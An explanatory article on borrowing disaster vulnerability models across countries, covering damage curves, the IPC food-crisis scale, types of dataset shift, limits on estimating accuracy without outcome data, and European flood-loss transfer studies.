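# When vulnerability models transfer across countries and when they silently fail

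## What a vulnerability model is and why countries borrow them

A vulnerability model is a rule or computer program that estimates how much harm a shock, such as a drought, flood or epidemic, will do to a population, based on facts about that population. It might estimate how many people will run short of food, how many houses will need repair or how many patients will die. Governments, aid agencies and insurers use these estimates to decide where to send food or money before anyone has counted the damage. Many of the countries that most need a model have too few records to build one, so they use a model from elsewhere. This is a transfer from the source country, where people built and fitted the model, to the target country, which uses it. A transfer can go wrong without anyone noticing in time, as in Malawi in 2016, when a drought insurance model at first estimated little harm in a season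 that left millions of people short of food.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Specialists split the risk of a disaster into three parts. In the definitions of PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a page on the UN's disaster-risk site, the hazard is the process or event that may cause loss, such as a storm. Exposure is the people, housing and other assets that lie in its path. Vulnerability covers the physical, social, economic and environmental characteristics that make those people and assets susceptible to harm. A calculation needs a number, so modellers usually reduce vulnerability to the share of the exposed people or assets that a shock of a given strength will harm. The UN's disaster-risk office, in UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), treats disaster risk as a function of the three, and the simplest such function is a product:

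expected harm = hazard probability × exposure × share harmed

An invented district has 200,000 people in farming households. A severe drought comes in one year out of ten, and when it does, 30% of these people run short of food. Expected harm is 0.1 × 200,000 × 0.3, or 6,000 people a year averaged over many years. If a milder drought comes one year in five and harms 5%, it adds 0.2 × 200,000 × 0.05, or 2,000 people a year. A model that covers many strengths of drought adds up one such product for each. Once a severe drought is under way, its probability is 1, and a relief agency wants the figure for this year, which is 200,000 × 0.3, or 60,000 people.

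An outsider can learn some of these factors much more easily than others. Satellites measure rainfall almost everywhere, and a census gives a rough count of people. To learn the share harmed, somebody has to visit the district after a drought and find out who went hungry. Suppose nobody has done that, and an analyst takes the 30% from a neighbouring country when the true share is 60%. The analyst then forecasts that 60,000 people will need food, when the true number is 120,000. Checking the rainfall map, the population figure and the arithmetic would not expose the error, because all three are correct.

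### The forms a model takes

The simplest vulnerability model is a damage curve, a line on a graph that shows the share of value lost at each strength of the shock. For floods, the strength is usually the depth of the water. In an invented example, a house loses 10% of its value in half a metre of water and 40% in two metres. *Are flood damage models converging to “reality”?* (Molinari, Scorzini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes empirical models, which researchers fit to damage data from real floods, from synthetic ones, which experts build by judging what water at a given height would ruin. Some models use little besides depth, while INSYDE, a synthetic model from Italy, simulates the flooding of a building step by step and takes 23 inputs.

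A crop-water model does a similar job for drought. The program keeps a running account of the water in the soil, adding rain and subtracting what the crop uses, and compares the crop's water use over the season with the amount it needs for a full harvest. A widely used formula from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization converts the shortfall into lost yield:

share of yield lost = K × (1 − actual water use ÷ full water use)

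K is the crop's sensitivity to a lack of water. For maize over a whole season it is about 1.25, so a field that gets 80% of the water it needs loses about a quarter of its yield. How much hunger follows depends on whether households can buy food, sell animals or find paid work, which varies greatly by country.

A disease transmission model divides the population into groups and moves people between them day by day. The simplest version has three groups: people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. If an infected person passes the disease to 0.5 others a day and stays infectious for four days, each early case leads to two more. To estimate deaths, modellers also need the share of infected people of each age who die. Early in a new epidemic, they have these figures only from the places the disease reached first.

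A machine-learning classifier is trained on a table of past cases. Each row might be one district in one month, with columns for rainfall, food prices and reports of fighting, and a last column for whether a food crisis followed. An algorithm searches for the combinations of inputs that best separate the rows with a crisis from those without. A random forest, for instance, is a large set of decision trees. Each tree splits its own random sample of the rows into smaller and smaller groups, and the forest combines the trees' predictions. A random forest can also predict an amount. One of the nine models that Molinari and colleagues compared is a random forest that predicts the share of a building's value lost. Its developers fitted it to data from 1,330 compensation claims after a 2014 flood in the Italian province of Modena.

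In an expert classification, trained analysts compare whatever evidence they can find with a published table of criteria and choose a category, rather than using a fixed equation. The main example for hunger is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification.

### The IPC scale and FEWS NET

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale: minimal (phase 1), stressed (2), crisis (3), emergency (4) and famine (5). Phase 3 and above counts as a crisis. According to FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, an area is in a given phase when at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. An area of a million people with 190,000 people in phase 3 or worse therefore doesn't qualify as phase 3. Famine has three thresholds: at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition reaches 30%, and two people in every 10,000 die each day. Analysts may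 classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence that the area has crossed two of the thresholds and signs that it has probably crossed the third.

FEWS NET, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, is a US-funded service that classifies food insecurity on this scale and projects it eight months ahead. The US Agency for International Development created it in 1985, after famines killed more than a million people in Africa (Magadzire, Galu and Verdin, *How climate forecasts strengthen food security*). Its analysts write down their assumptions about the coming season, and climate scientists review the ones about rain. For a period six to eight months away, the analysts may have nothing better than historical averages. As the period approaches, they use seasonal forecasts and then actual rainfall data. FEWS NET calls its work "IPC-compatible", meaning that it follows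 key IPC protocols but does not have to wait for the agreement among governments and agencies that a full IPC analysis requires. The US government suspended the service for six months in early 2025, and in the summer of 2026 it paused reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. The State Department told NPR that coverage of all three would resume in September (*Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down*, 2026).

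### Why countries with few records borrow models

To fit its own vulnerability model, a country needs data on past shocks and their outcomes. A place that has a severe drought once a decade has only about four examples in forty years, even with perfect records, which are rare. The standard international source is EM-DAT, a disaster database compiled since the 1980s. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* reports that only 13% of the disasters in Africa and 23% of those in South Asia in the database from 2000 to 2019 had any figure for economic losses. More than half of EM-DAT's heat events come from nine countries, and very few come from sub-Saharan Africa. According to EM-DAT (2024), the gaps depend partly on a country's income and on the type and severity of the disaster, so treating them as random may bias an analysis. Flood models for crops are also scarce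 and often unvalidated, according to Bill-Weilandt, Sairam and colleagues, who reviewed 20 models of flood damage to rice from 12 countries.

For epidemics and famines the outcome that matters most is death, and much of the world does not register deaths routinely. In 2015–19 high-income countries registered 99.6% of their deaths and sub-Saharan Africa 6.5%, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study. Even the 6.5% depends partly on modelling, because its denominator is an estimate of how many people died. Data on causes of death are scarcer still. Of an estimated 61 million deaths in 2023, countries reported about 21 million with a cause, and only about 12 million with a cause specific enough to be useful, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) report *World Health Statistics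 2026* (2026). Reporting is also slow. WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) reports that just 18% of countries were sending WHO their mortality data within a year at the end of 2025.

Household surveys fill part of the gap. Interviewers ask women about the children they have borne and lost, and statisticians estimate death rates from their answers. The main programme of this kind, the Demographic and Health Surveys, supplied 57% of the data on deaths of children under five that UN demographers used for the least developed countries in their 2024 population estimates, and for some countries 80% to 90% of all the data. These figures come from *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), the Population Reference Bureau's account of a meeting of survey specialists. Most of the programme's money has come from abroad. In early 2025 the US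 government cancelled a $236.8 million contract that was to run until 2029, halting more than two dozen surveys, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. A $39 million Gates Foundation grant, which ends in 2028, allowed the surveys already in progress to continue, but the Population Reference Bureau reports little success so far in finding other donors.

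Borrowing a model takes much less work than building one. An analyst with a rainfall map, a population count and a borrowed damage curve can produce an estimate in an afternoon.

### Five ways to move a model

The methods differ in how much of the target country finds its way into the model.

1. Copy it unchanged. The analyst feeds local hazard and exposure data into the source country's model and accepts the result. Molinari and colleagues warn against doing this with a flood model from the Alps, where houses differ and floods carry a lot of sediment, in a flat coastal country like the Netherlands.
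2. Take parameters from a country or region judged similar. *Global flood depth-damage functions* (2017), a European Commission database for use where no local model exists, has one set of damage curves per continent and adjusts the maximum damage for each country using construction costs and economic indicators.
3. Have local experts customise it. The software stays the same, while people who know the country choose settings such as the main crop, the planting dates and the point at which a dry season counts as a drought.
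4. Fit one pooled model to many countries. The Global Burden of Disease mortality model first estimates effects common to the whole world, then trends for large regions, then an adjustment for each country. Where a country has almost no data of its own, its estimate has to lean on the others.
5. Refit it on a few local records. This is recalibration, and it can matter even within one country: a French flood model gave acceptable results for fast-rising floods but needed it for coastal ones.

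All five depend on the two countries being similar in some way, whether in the inputs, how common the harm is, how the inputs lead to it, or how officials record it.

### How modellers score a prediction

Judging a prediction requires ground truth, the best available record of what happened, and that record may be revised. Molinari and colleagues point out that Germany put its losses from the 2013 floods at €6.7 billion that year and at €8.2 billion a few years later. For food crises, the ground truth is often an IPC phase. The phase is a judgement by a group of analysts, and aid affects it. FEWS NET marks some areas on its maps with an exclamation mark because they would probably be at least one phase worse without food assistance. A correct warning can therefore look wrong afterwards if it brought in enough food.

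When ground truth comes late or not at all, a model can fail silently. Its results are wrong, but its inputs, outputs and routine checks all look normal. The invented district with the neighbour's 30% is an example.

Modellers normally split their records into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they use to score it. Developers of flood models who validate them at all often take the test data from the same region or country as the training data. Molinari and colleagues caution that a good score on such data does not justify using the model in a different setting.

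For yes-or-no warnings the scoring starts from four counts. Suppose a model covers 200 cases, each one district in one season, and a food crisis occurred in 20 of them:

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Model warned | 15 | 10 (false alarms) |
| Model did not warn | 5 (misses) | 170 |

The model was right in 185 cases out of 200, or 92.5%, but a model that never warned anybody would have been right in 90%. Forecasters of rare events therefore use measures that ignore the 170 easy cases, in which there was no crisis and no warning. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of crises that the model caught, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here and drops sharply if either is low.

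Most classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold above which a score triggers a warning. A lower threshold means fewer misses and usually more false alarms. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, so it doesn't require the user to pick one. A perfect model gets 1. A model with no skill gets, on average, the share of cases that were crises, because random warnings are correct at that rate no matter how many are issued. In the example, that share is 0.10.

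Scores are hard to compare across borders because the no-skill value changes from country to country. A PR-AUC of 0.4 is four times the no-skill value in a country where a tenth of cases are crises, but worse than random guessing in one where half of them are. F1 has the same problem. A system that warned everywhere, every season, would get an F1 of 0.18 in the first country and 0.67 in the second, where it would score as well as the model in the table.

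## What a borrowed model assumes and how it can be wrong without any sign

Damage curves, crop-water models and random forests all answer the same kind of question: given these facts, how likely is this harm? In symbols, each one estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given the inputs X. In the invented drought district, X is the rainfall deficit and Y is whether a person runs short of food. Let P stand for probabilities in the source country and Q for probabilities in the target country. An analyst who borrows a model unchanged is betting that

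P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X)

Countries can differ in many ways and still satisfy this equation. Statisticians sort the differences into types because a remedy for one type can make another worse.

### Four kinds of shift

Under input shift, the inputs take different values in the target country but lead to the same outcomes:

P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X)

Severe drought might come one year in three instead of one in ten, and still leave 30% of people short of food each time. This is usually called covariate shift, and it is the mildest of the four. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats a predictor as equally valid in both places when only the population's characteristics differ, but adds that its results are not guaranteed in conditions missing from the source data. If the target country has droughts worse than any in the source records, the model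 has to extrapolate.

Under prevalence shift, the outcome is more or less common, but looks the same when it occurs:

P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y)

A disease may be ten times as common in one country as in another and cause the same symptoms in both. Textbooks call this label shift or prior probability shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) reserves "prior probability shift" for problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and "covariate shift" for problems where the inputs cause the outcome. Low rainfall is a cause of hunger, and hunger can lower goat prices because hungry households sell their animals. A food-crisis model that uses both rainfall and goat prices can therefore face both shifts at once.

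Relationship shift breaks the equation directly:

P(X) = Q(X), while P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X)

The same deficit harms more people in the target country, perhaps because fewer people there have savings. This is concept shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider the hardest of the three standard types of dataset shift.

Measurement shift concerns the record. If R is the outcome as officials write it down, then

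P(R | Y) ≠ Q(R | Y)

Measurement shift occurs when countries record the same outcome differently. One might count a house as damaged when an inspector finds cracks, and another when the owner files a claim. Castro and colleagues call the medical equivalent annotation shift, and give the example of health centres that use slightly different grading scales. The analyst has only the recorded outcome R, never the true outcome Y, and so can't distinguish measurement shift from relationship shift in the data. A relationship shift makes the model wrong about hunger, but after a measurement shift the model may still be right about hunger and score badly because the record uses another scale.

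### What the inputs can reveal

Comparing the two countries' rainfall will reveal an input shift. It will also reveal a prevalence shift, because where crises are more common, so are the conditions that go with them. Relationship shift and measurement shift don't change the inputs when they occur alone, so the comparison will miss them. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes what happens when the threshold for a positive is raised. Positives become rarer and their link to the inputs changes, but the inputs stay the same. For example, a government that starts declaring a crisis when 30% of people are in need, instead of 20%, will record fewer crises in the same weather.

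Even when a change is visible, its type is hard to identify. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in image characteristics can move a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease prevalence. Its framework for separating the two covers only prevalence shift, input shift and a mixture, so it has no category for a relationship shift. According to *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from data without outcomes. Specialists sometimes disagree even about a known case. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, objects to a 2023 method whose developers described a change in class proportions as covariate shift.

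Moving a model from one country to another probably involves several shifts at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem of inputs and their relationship to the outcome both changing impossible to solve with the methods available in 2012.

### The same rule where crises are rare

Suppose a warning rule catches 80% of crises and correctly gives no alarm in 90% of the districts without one. In the source country, 500 of 1,000 districts are in crisis. The rule catches 400 of them and raises false alarms in 50 of the other 500 districts, so 400 of its 450 alarms, or 89%, are right. The target country also has 1,000 districts, but only 50 are in crisis. The rule catches 40 and raises 95 false alarms among the other 950. Now 40 of its 135 alarms are right, a precision of 30%. In general,

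precision = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of districts in crisis, d is the recall (0.8) and f is the share of non-crises that trigger an alarm (0.1).

The rule itself is no worse than before. Moreo's paper explains that if a crisis looks the same in the inputs wherever it occurs, any fixed rule will react to it at the same rate, so d and f carry over and only p changes. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 89.5% because the target country has more easy cases. An agency that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement, even though 70% of the districts to which it sent food had no crisis. The lack of an alarm is more reliable in the target country, where about 1% of the districts without one are in crisis, compared with 18% in the source country.

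### The silent case

Prevalence shift changes the number of alarms, but a difference in vulnerability may not. Suppose two countries have identical rainfall records, but a given rainfall deficit harms 10% of people in the source country and 40% in the target country. The borrowed model issues the same forecasts for both countries, so it predicts a quarter of the true harm in the target country.

The analyst can run any check on the inputs and outputs and find nothing wrong. The rainfall lies within the range of the source data and has the same average and spread. The forecasts, and any confidence the model reports, look like those that proved right in the source country. All of these checks depend only on the rainfall and the model, which are the same in both countries, so a check that raised an alarm about the target country would also raise one about the source country, where the model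 is correct.

Differences like this often come from a variable that nobody recorded. Suppose that in both countries the deficit harms 5% of people in households with a non-farm wage and 45% of everyone else. If seven in eight people in one country live in a household with such a wage, 10% of its population is harmed. If only one in eight do in the other country, 40% is harmed. If the data included wages, the relationship would be the same in both countries, and the analyst would see a large shift in the inputs and could allow for it.

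*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) built such a case from real data by leaving education out of a model, training it on people in West Virginia and applying it in Maryland. The model did worse in Maryland, where education has a different distribution. The paper notes that recording an extra variable can often cost less than collecting enough outcomes from the new place. This helps if the analyst can guess which variable is missing. Missing variables are common in tables of this kind, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). They matter less in image recognition, because people label the same picture the same way everywhere.

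### What theory says about error in a new country

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit on a yes-or-no model's error in a new population. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Error is the share of cases that the model gets wrong. Divergence measures how far the two countries' inputs differ in ways that matter to models of the type in use. To estimate it, an analyst trains a classifier to tell which country each row of data came from. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single model of that type could achieve. The analyst can estimate source error and divergence from available data, but estimating λ requires outcomes from the target country.

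In a simple example of silent failure, a deficit occurs in 30% of seasons in both countries, but it never causes a crisis in the source country and always causes one in the target country. The borrowed model always predicts no crisis, so its source error is 0, and the divergence is also 0. Any single model must be wrong about the deficit seasons in one country or the other, so λ is 0.3. The borrowed model's target error is also 0.3. The limit is correct but doesn't help, because calculating λ requires already knowing the outcomes in the target country.

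A borrowed model can fail even if the relationship between inputs and outcomes is the same in both countries, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their example can be restated in terms of rainfall. Suppose the source records contain seasons with 101, 103 and 105 mm, none of which led to a crisis, while the target country has seasons with 102, 104 and 106 mm, all of which do. The two ranges are almost identical, but no reading occurs in both countries, so nothing contradicts the assumption that the same input implies the same outcome. A model fitted to the source records predicts no crisis and is wrong every time. They proved that for any learning method, some target of this sort exists on which it has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the cases wrong. A small divergence and a small λ together do guarantee success.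 Real hunger doesn't depend on single millimetres of rain, but the assumption of an unchanged relationship is useful in practice only where the source records contain comparable cases.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an analyst can at least measure a borrowed model's accuracy, without trying to improve it. It shows that for an arbitrary model this is possible only if the assumptions about the shift, the source data and the target inputs together leave just one candidate for Q(Y | X). Measuring the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best model. The paper also shows that no single method works for both input shift and prevalence shift, even when the shift is known to be one or the other.

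For example, suppose the analyst sees only that the warning rule raised 135 alarms in 1,000 target districts, compared with 450 in the source country. If the cause is prevalence shift, d and f are unchanged. If the cause is input shift, a district with an alarm still has an 89% chance of being in crisis, and a district without one still has an 18% chance.

| | Prevalence shift | Input shift |
|---|---|---|
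| Crises among the 135 districts with an alarm | 40 | 120 |
| Crises among the 865 districts without an alarm | 10 | 157 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 89% |
| Share of all districts judged correctly | 89.5% | 82.8% |

Both columns have the same source data and the same number of alarms, but one has 50 districts in crisis and the other has 277.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

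Researchers have still built many tools that estimate a model's accuracy in a new place from inputs alone. Each must rely on the kind of assumption that Garg and colleagues describe.

The oldest approach, importance weighting, gives more weight to the source cases that resemble the target country. If a model is right in 95% of normal seasons and 70% of droughts, and droughts make up a fifth of the source records, its accuracy on those records is 90%. If droughts make up three fifths of the target country's seasons, its estimated accuracy there is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 95%, or 80%. This estimate is correct if the relationship between conditions and outcomes is the same in both places. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as the common assumption of such methods.

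Other tools use the model's own confidence. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, starts with source cases whose outcomes are known. If the model is right in 85% of them, the analyst finds the confidence level that 85% of the cases exceed. If only 70% of the target cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy there is 70%. This assumes that confidence is related to correctness in the target country as it is in the source country. In tests on new photograph collections, the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the photographs showed familiar classes but unfamiliar varieties, as if a dog recogniser were shown new breeds, the average error was 7 to 18 points. A new country seems more like the unfamiliar breeds. In the silent case the method would fail completely, because identical rainfall produces identical confidence.

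Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) refine this approach in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* by adjusting the confidence separately for each class, which matters when crises are rare. They tested their tool, MOVAL, in 6,572 settings and reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with earlier methods. They fit the adjustment on source data, so it must also hold in the target population. They focus on changes in how the inputs were recorded, such as a different scanner.

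An analyst who assumes prevalence shift can use the number of alarms to estimate the share of districts in crisis, p, and from that the model's accuracy. In the example, 13.5% of districts have an alarm, so 0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.135, which gives p = 5%. If the cause is input shift instead, the true share is 28% and the estimate is badly wrong. Moreo proved that estimating how common an outcome is, predicting a model's accuracy and calibrating its probabilities are equivalent problems, in the sense that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. An agency that cannot tell how many districts are in crisis therefore cannot avoid the problem by estimating the model's accuracy instead.

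Another method trains two copies of a model on the same data with different random settings and uses the share of cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. But copies fitted to the same records can share mistakes. On product reviews, this estimate was off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for the confidence threshold. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on evidence from the model under evaluation, and adds a separate, more general model as a guide. This helps if the outside model contains relevant information about the target country. A general model that had also learned about drought from the source country's records would repeat the error.

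Some researchers train a second model to predict the accuracy of the first. The evaluator in *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) learns from other datasets where the true accuracy is known. It therefore needs outcome data from other places, and the link between visible shift and lost accuracy has to be the same in the new place. Garg and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. A correction learned from familiar varieties cut one method's error on unfamiliar ones from 24 points to 13, but the confidence threshold was off by only 10 without any such training. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) instead trains a second model to predict where the first will err. It tests this on income models fitted in one US state and applied in the others over five years. All the data come from the same national census, which removes most of the measurement shift that a move between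 countries would bring.

Most of the strong results in this literature come from images and text, where the relationship between input and label is relatively stable. The assumption of stability is weakest for tables of rainfall, prices and household facts. Collecting more target inputs without known outcomes does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a list of plausible answers and must include the right one at a set rate for every class. It shows that, without an assumption linking the two populations, even unlimited target inputs cannot determine how long the lists need to be, so it uses a sample of target cases with known outcomes. If there are no such cases, the nearest substitute is a held-out-country test, which scores the model in a country whose outcomes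 are known but whose data were not used to fit it.

### When people act on the forecast

Outcomes can also be misleading, because a forecast of harm is supposed to prompt help. The model forecasts what will happen without help, but the recorded outcomes include the effects of any help people received.

In the input-shift column of the table, 120 of the 135 districts with an alarm are heading for a crisis. If the government sends food to all 135 and prevents 80 of the crises, officials record 40 crises, so 30% of the alarms appear to have been right, when the true figure is 89%. They would record the same result under prevalence shift with no aid, when 70% of the alarms really were false. Officials therefore cannot tell from the record of those districts whether they had a good model and successful relief or a poor model and no relief.

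The mistake can then feed back into the model. If an analyst refits the model to these records, it will link such conditions with fewer crises, and the next alarm may be weaker or may not come. In effect, the aid has caused a relationship shift. Epidemic forecasts have the same problem, because people who hear that many will die may stay at home, and fewer die. A warning can also make a crisis worse, for example if traders hear that a famine is coming and hoard grain.

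One remedy is to record the aid and judge what would have happened without it, as FEWS NET does with the exclamation marks on its maps. That judgement is itself a forecast, and nobody can observe whether it was right. Districts without an alarm are better evidence if they received no aid. In the example they contain 157 crises if the cause was input shift and 10 if it was prevalence shift, so even a small survey of them would show which it was. But agencies with limited budgets have little reason to survey places where their model predicts no crisis.

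## Flood and building damage curves carried between countries

Floods are easier to learn from than food crises because people can price the damage to each house afterward. Researchers have applied damage curves from one country to a flood in another and compared the estimates with the recorded losses. The estimates ranged from less than half to fourteen times the recorded loss.

### How modellers make a damage curve

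To fit an empirical curve, a modeller needs to know how deep the water was at each flooded house and what the repairs cost. Both can come from insurance or compensation claims, or interviews with the owners. Dividing the repair cost by the cost of rebuilding the house gives the loss ratio, which is easier to move between countries than the repair cost itself because local prices enter the calculation separately. The modeller then picks a shape, such as a straight line or a square-root curve that rises steeply and then flattens, and adjusts it to minimise the squared errors.

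Suppose three houses stood in 0.25, 1 and 2.25 metres of water and lost 6%, 8% and 16% of their value. For a curve of the form

loss = b × √depth

the best b is the sum of √depth × loss divided by the sum of the depths, or (0.5 × 6 + 1 × 8 + 1.5 × 16) ÷ 3.5, which is 10. The fitted curve gives 5%, 10% and 15% for the three houses. It also gives 20% for a house in four metres of water, although none of the records comes from water that deep.

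A synthetic damage curve is built without flood records. Experts imagine water rising through a typical house and list what the owner would have to replace at each depth. They multiply each component's unit price by its quantity and by the share the water would ruin, then divide the total by the value of the house to get the loss ratio. For example, suppose a metre of water in a $10,000 house would ruin 50 square metres of flooring at $15 per square metre, 45 square metres of plaster at $10 per square metre and three doors at $100 each. The loss is $1,500, so the loss ratio is 15%. Repeating the calculation at other depths produces the whole curve.

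Now suppose a metre of water covers 5,000 such houses, worth $50 million in all. The 15% curve puts the damage at $7.5 million. A curve from a country where people build in mud brick, which can collapse in standing water, might give 40%, or $20 million. If the houses are in fact mud brick and the government has borrowed the 15% curve, its repair fund will be $12.5 million short. As with the invented drought district, the depth map and the other inputs are correct, so checking them would not reveal the error. (The depth map usually comes from a river model, which may itself be a borrowed one.)

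### Nearby records or varied records

In August 2005 the river Lech flooded homes around Reutte, in the Austrian Alps, after dikes failed. Cammerer, Thieken and Lammel (2013), in *Adaptability and transferability of flood loss functions in residential areas*, estimated the damage with 19 functions developed in Germany and compared the results with official compensation records, which listed 70 cases of damage to homes, totalling €1.9 million. Because the sample was small, the team accepted any estimate between €1.4 million and €2.7 million.

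Three of the functions were already in common use for lowland rivers. For a house in one metre of water, they give losses of 2%, 4% and 27%. With the same simulated water depths and house values, their total damage estimates were €0.8 million, €2.6 million and €9.1 million, and only the €2.6 million estimate fell within the accepted range. An analyst with no Austrian loss records would have had little reason to choose the function that produced it over the others.

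The team fitted the other 16 functions to telephone interviews with German households flooded in 2002, 2005 and 2006. Eight were fitted to all 1,121 households with a usable loss ratio, and their estimates of €3.7 million to €6.0 million were all too high. The other eight were fitted to only the 415 households in Bavaria, just across the border from the valley. They gave estimates of €1.8 million to €2.9 million, and seven of these fell within the range.

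The two samples differed most in deep water. Above 1.5 metres, the average house lost 22% of its value in the full sample and 9.5% in the Bavarian one. The households outside Bavaria lived in the Elbe basin, where the 2002 flood was more extreme and included flash floods in the mountains. Cammerer and colleagues suspect that the violence of that flood and differences between the buildings raised the losses, which would make this a relationship shift caused by factors that the curve leaves out.

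The consequences are larger for planning than for a single flood. The team combined the 19 functions with three estimates of local house values and calculated the damage from a once-in-300-years flood. The highest result was 18 times the lowest, but the ratio fell to 2.3 among the 29 combinations that had passed the 2005 test. The 2005 flood was roughly a once-in-330-years event, so it was an unusually good test for this purpose.

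The Austrian result favours a small set of nearby records over a large mixed set, but an exchange of models between Germany and the Netherlands seems to favour the mixed set. In *Regional and Temporal Transferability of Multivariable Flood Damage Models*, Wagenaar, Lüdtke and colleagues (2018) used interviews from six German floods between 2002 and 2013 and compensation records from one Dutch flood, on the river Meuse in December 1993. For each country they fitted random forests and Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probability tables that can still make a prediction when some inputs are missing. They trained each model on 350 randomly chosen records from its own country and tested it on 200 from each country, repeating the procedure 1,000 times so that the results did not depend on a single random sample.

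The German models predicted Dutch losses much better than the Dutch models predicted German ones. Wagenaar and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in the German data. Most of the Dutch houses stood in less than two metres of water, in one small region with similar buildings. The German records include houses like these, but also flooded cellars, much deeper water and buildings from both the former East Germany and Bavaria. The German models could therefore usually interpolate for Dutch houses, while the Dutch models often had to extrapolate for German ones. In several tests, using more records from the same source did not significantly improve predictions.

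The Dutch models also failed silently. Every model gave a range meant to contain the true loss in 90% of cases. In the Netherlands, the Dutch Bayesian network's ranges contained it almost exactly that often. In Germany, the Dutch models' ranges were still narrow but often missed the true loss. The German models' ranges contained it about 80% of the time in both countries. An analyst in Germany with no loss records might well have preferred the Dutch models because their ranges were narrower.

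The two studies can be reconciled. The full German sample in the Austrian test included the Bavarian households, which were similar to those in the target valley. But the functions had few inputs that could distinguish a Bavarian flood from one on the Elbe, so they averaged the two. Wagenaar's German models also used the flood's duration and rarity, which probably made it easier to identify comparable cases. The Dutch records were as uniform as the Bavarian ones but didn't resemble the test floods. A nearby sample is a good choice if the analyst has reason to think its floods and houses are like the local ones. Otherwise a varied sample is safer, provided the model has inputs that can distinguish the relevant cases.

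*Residential flood loss estimated from Bayesian multilevel models* describes models fitted to data from 1,812 flooded German households. The models let the effect of each input differ between events, regions or flood types, while the estimates for each group still draw on data from the others. The effects of water depth and contamination on losses differed between flood types, even within one country.

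### What the recorded loss includes

Both of these tests treated the recorded losses as accurate. Molinari and colleagues also examined the records in a test at Lodi, in northern Italy, which the river Adda flooded in November 2002. They gave eight research groups the same data on water depths and buildings, and the groups applied nine models to 877 buildings. One group held the owners' compensation claims and released them only after all the estimates were in, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them. Claims existed for 345 of the buildings and came to about €6 million.

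| Origin of the model | Estimate (€ million) | Estimate ÷ claims | Correlation with claims, building by building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, synthetic, from Florence | 6 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Italy, random forest, from Modena | 8 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Italy, synthetic (INSYDE) | 9 | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| France, synthetic | 10 | 1.72 | 0.15 |
| Italy, depth curve, from Modena | 12 | 2.19 | 0.12 |
| Netherlands, depth curve | 14 | 2.61 | 0.13 |
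| Germany, depth, building type and quality | 30 | 5.30 | 0.13 |
| Austria and Switzerland, mountain floods | 50 | 9.03 | 0.15 |
| Japan, depth curve, data since 1954 | 77 | 13.97 | 0.13 |

The Italian models did better overall, as one would expect, though the French model was closer than one of them. The correlations in the last column are all weak (1 would mean that the estimates rose exactly in line with the claims, and 0 that the two had no linear relationship). Even the model with the perfect total, whose errors happened to cancel out, was a poor guide to individual buildings. It assumes no damage in less than 25 centimetres of water unless the house has a basement, so it predicted none for some buildings with significant losses. A good total for one flood is therefore weak evidence that a curve is right, and the same applies to the Austrian test, which also scored totals.

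Part of the spread came from how the models define the value at risk. Some multiply the loss ratio by the value of the whole building, and others by the value of the flooded floors only. Across all 877 buildings, the total value was €889 million for the Japanese, Austrian and Dutch models and between €368 million and €395 million for the Italian ones. Neither convention is wrong, but an analyst who borrows a curve has to use its convention too, because a ratio meant for flooded floors will overstate the loss if applied to a whole apartment block.

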